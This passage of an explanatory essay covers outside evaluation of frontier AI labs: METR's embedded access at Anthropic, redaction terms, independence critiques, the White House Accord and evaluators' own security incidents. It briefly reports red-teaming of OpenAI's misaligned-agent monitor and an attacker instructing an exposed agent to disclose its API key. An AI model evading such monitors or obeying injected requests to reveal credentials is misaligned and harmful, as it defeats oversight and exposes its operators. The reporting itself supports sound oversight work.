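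Internal auditors need no outside clearance, and the lab can use them without sending its secrets elsewhere. But the company pays their salaries, and they may own its shares. Their independence also depends on the board's willingness to protect them, so the public has little reason to rely on their findings alone.

### METR's access at Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a lab with this access are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders who can see the material can report their conclusions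 instead.

#### Scope and terms

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR will publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

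Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architectures. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic ran under a broader redaction rule. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR explains that so much of the key evidence is missing from its report because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.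 The report came out three weeks after the October announcement, but it may have kept the older terms because the work began in August.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lost much less to redaction. Apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A study of how a company does its research involves more trade secrets than a study of whether its agents misbehave. A study of who uses which model would probably fall in between, because a competitor would have little use for the number of people using each model but could use details of their projects.

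*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the autumn assessment. METR relied largely on the company's own data and surveys and about 15 staff interviews. "Employee-like" can also mean many things at a company where employees differ so much in what they may see.

No published account of the October terms appears to specify who can end the access. Anthropic made the commitment alone and no law requires it, so the company can presumably withdraw. Any of the four companies in METR's spring study could have withdrawn partway. Ending the access now would at least be embarrassing, because Anthropic has announced the commitment and Amodei wants Congress to require the same of competitors.

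#### First findings

METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, was the part that reached the news, for example in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate depends a good deal on the method. METR found that ability grew 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers' models. The researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

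METR disagrees with the company more clearly in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had little reason to publish this finding if its role were merely to approve Anthropic's account.

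Neither document addresses who may use the strongest models. An embedded team could use its promised access to examine this, by comparing the company's rules with the permissions it grants and asking how executives use the models. METR has not announced such a study.

METR has also worked inside OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the company's system for detecting misaligned agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. Such a test gives a more definite answer than interviews can, because a monitor either catches the attack or doesn't. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that access is not enough without expertise and tests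 that others can repeat.

#### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a company would probably have to refuse to audit it. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts no money from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has no legal power, so Anthropic is free to stop working with it.

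Gyges wrote in September, a month before the terms came out, and the terms address part of the criticism. A company that wanted only flattering reviews would probably not have given up its veto or let METR complain about redactions. METR has also raised about $71 million in new commitments, which should let it hire. But six people still can't watch everything a company of that size does, and the existing friendships remain despite the new funding.

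The strongest objection is the one about legal power, which challenges the comparison with banks that Amodei and Anthropic both make. The law requires large banks to have supervisors working inside them, and a bank can't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. METR has to consider whether it will lose the access it needs for its next report if this one is harsh, so it could soften its wording while still being completely honest.

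Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and it is talking to others. Having several evaluators makes it harder for the company to dismiss one without the rest noticing, but it also exposes the company's secrets to more outsiders.

### The White House Accord

The US government has also asked for outside checks, though not by law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

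The auditors therefore have to start before the standards exist, and it is still unclear what they will check. "Internal controls" could include who may use an unreleased model, who can switch off its safeguards and whether executives follow the rules. The term could equally mean little more than having written procedures. The standards would be much more useful if they required auditors to test every top-tier permission and a sample of the rest.

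Each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. That system has produced some notorious failures, but it works tolerably well where the law punishes auditors who approve false accounts. The accord is voluntary, so an AI auditor has less to fear from approving too easily than from losing the client.

### When the checkers become a risk

Outside checks give more people access. If each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a serious breach, adding six outside evaluators to a list of 1,000 raises the total risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. Adding them to a list of 20 raises it from 2.0% to 2.6%, an increase of almost a third. Evaluators therefore increase the risk of a breach most, proportionally, where the list is shortest, which is also where the danger of unobserved abuse is greatest.

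METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents in an August update. In March, for example, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a login, but a fault in the AI-written software silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server, told one of the agents to reveal its API key and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and the developer had given it the credits for free.

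The theft was expensive but did no serious harm. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. METR keeps its most sensitive material, such as access to unreleased models and details of how companies train them, behind separate barriers to limit the harm from such thefts.

The May incident came closer to exposing secrets. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, attempted to deceive staff and used AI agents to search for flaws. In the same period, a bug in METR's public website exposed an internal database. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but some data from sensitive models had been included by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never found it, although they had briefly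 probed that part of the site.

An evaluator is an attractive target for attackers because it may hold secrets from several competing labs and has a much smaller security budget than any of them. Embedding evaluators in the lab reduces this problem. If METR's staff read Anthropic's documents on Anthropic's laptops, the documents can stay on systems Anthropic monitors, and an attack on METR's own website is less likely to expose them. However, embedded evaluators lose some independence, since the company can see what they read and whom they contact.

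Narrow permissions help most. A person who checks the access list needs to see the list, the applications for access and some of the logs, but doesn't need to use the model or copy its weights. The lab should vet evaluators and log their work as strictly as it does for employees with the same permissions, preferably in logs that company managers can read only with the consent of someone outside management.

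A company that would rather not be examined can also use security as an excuse, since each additional person with access does add some risk. But a lab that gives thousands of contractors access to its models, as Anthropic did, can't plausibly claim that six vetted evaluators are too many.
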